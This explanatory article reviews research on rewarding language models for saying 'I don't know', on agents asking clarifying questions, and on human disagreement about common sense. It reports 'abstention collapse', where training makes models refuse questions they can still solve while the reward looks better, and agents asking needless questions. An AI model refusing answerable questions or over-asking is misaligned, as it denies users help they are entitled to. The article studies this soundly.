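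One simple safeguard is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When the question didn't state the scoring rule, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers from 71% to 61%, and its scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Most users would probably prefer the model with the safeguard, but it would score ten points lower in a ranking by accuracy. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. It can't catch an error that the model makes both times, which may account for many of the remaining wrong answers.

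Better scoring can't supply missing knowledge, either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training data contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new scoring is meant to teach the model, in later stages of training, to abstain instead of making those errors.

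### Training models to say "I don't know"

Using the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning is unstable. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. According to *KARL* (2026), if only right answers earn a reward, abstention disappears early in training. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can have the opposite result, "abstention collapse". Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

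A small change in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question, although it had never abstained when the reward was −0.5. The method did not reduce errors on open-ended questions, because the model initially said "I don't know" so rarely that there were too few examples to reward.

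Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how a model can drift into refusing everything. If a model loses points on average by answering, abstaining more often raises its score towards zero. Training may then make it abstain more in general, including on questions it would get right. As answers become rare, the training signal that could restore them weakens, and so does the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meanwhile, the average reward rises, which might make training look successful. In the paper's experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for language models to stop answering questions they could still solve.

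The training method can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Many versions divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right four times. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are 1 and −3, their average is −1 and their standard deviation is 2, so the adjusted values are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, which again gives +1 and −1. The model therefore gets the same signal from that group whether the user has asked for 75% or 90% certainty.

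In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) removed the division. Removing it preserves the differences between penalties but lets very large penalties dominate training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, each with a stated target, and tested it on eight sets of questions that also covered science. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. An earlier method that kept the division hardly responded to the target.

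The model still fell nine points short of the 90% target. On average, per 100 questions, raising the target cut wrong answers from about 26 to 10 and right answers from about 55 to 41. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the model would lose about 90 points, more than twice what it would gain from right answers. It had learned to be more cautious when asked, but it would have scored better by never answering, as would the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

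Che and colleagues instead recommend having the model answer every question and report its confidence. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence reports. The software then withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, which the user can set after training. Because the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to refuse everything. In their experiments, this method let models answer more questions and improved their accuracy and calibration. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes varying the reward for refusing from question to question. Refusing earns a larger reward on questions that the model rarely answered correctly before this training, and the reward also changes if the model starts refusing too often or too rarely.

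These methods teach a model to act on its uncertainty, an improvement over the agents that detected missing evidence but answered anyway. They help less with anomalies the model doesn't detect, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no uncertainty to act on. Newer models reject far more nonsense questions than older ones did, so companies have clearly made some progress on detection too, but they haven't published enough about their training to show which changes were responsible.

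### Agents that ask too much or too little

When an agent lacks information, asking for it is often better than abstaining. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested when agents ask. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed details from the instructions, such as which file to use, what counts as a "top" customer or which team should get a report. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. The final test has 285 altered tasks from three existing collections. In one condition, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details.

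The table shows results for four of the five models on 100 tasks involving various software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with details missing | Solved when it could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
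| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Letting these models ask the user questions recovered much of the lost performance, but none did as well as with full instructions. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, about 168 per 100 attempts compared with about 80 for Claude Opus 4.5, and gained only one point more from them. In 20 of the 100 tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail without asking, so some of GPT-5.2's questions must have been unnecessary. A model that reviewed the attempts judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for needless clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything. The Gemini models more often asked too little.

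How much a model loses by asking too few questions depends on the task. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly higher than with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and did not improve, but it had already solved 79% without asking. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A vague detail in an instruction could be more harmful than a missing one. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. People seldom leave an obvious blank in a request, so vague wording may be the more realistic test.

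Models adjust how often they ask questions when told how available the user is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. The average share of intermediate goals it met rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. It also asked more often when the missing detail was essential than when it was not.

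The simulated user always knew the missing details and was always available. A real manager may be away or may not know, and will probably lose patience with an agent that asks 168 questions per 100 tasks. Pu and colleagues measured existing models and left training for later work. A training reward for good questions would need to include a penalty for interrupting someone, and the results on abstention suggest that this penalty would have to be set carefully. If it is too small, the agent may ask about everything, and if it is too large, the agent may stop asking.

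### How far people agree on common sense

A program can check the answers to factual questions, so it can score abstention automatically. To train common sense more generally, developers often rely on people to label what is sensible, which assumes that the labellers agree. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested that assumption in 2024. They collected ratings of 4,407 claims from 2,046 people, according to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*. Each person rated 50 claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

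People agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world. Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims, and most of the groups they found contained few people or few claims. Differences in race or political leaning explained little of the variation. Nobody had rated all 4,407 claims, so a model predicted most of the answers used to find the groups. The group sizes are therefore less certain than the ratings.

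Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, applied the same measure to 35 language models. A model's consensus score is the share of claims on which it agrees with the human majority, and its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is

√(consensus × awareness)

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Users did not tend to prefer the models that scored higher.

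The results for people matter more for training. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves and compared how commonsensical each half found the claims. The correlation was only 0.60. Chance explains part of the disagreement, since each claim had about 23 raters, or about 11 or 12 per half. But some claims do divide people. Of 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. If a developer asked three people from a population split that way and used the majority view as the label, the label would be "agree" about 61% of the time and "disagree" the other 39%. For the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, which 89% accepted, the label would be "agree" about 97% of the time.

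A single label hides this difference, so a model trained on such labels learns both claims as equally settled. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers to existing common-sense tests. They also found that many models were almost completely certain about claims that divided people, and suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible because it favours a single high-reward answer.

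The study measures whether people agree with statements, some of them proverbs, rather than what they do when something goes wrong. Drivers who disagree about the secret of success may still agree that a traffic light that has been red for five minutes is probably broken. Human labels are therefore likely to be more dependable for teaching a model to notice physical oddities than for teaching it which requests are improper or when a problem justifies interrupting someone. On those questions, a developer who trains on the majority view also has to decide whose majority to use. Whiting and Watts recruited their raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them claims in English, so even their large sample describes the common sense of one group.
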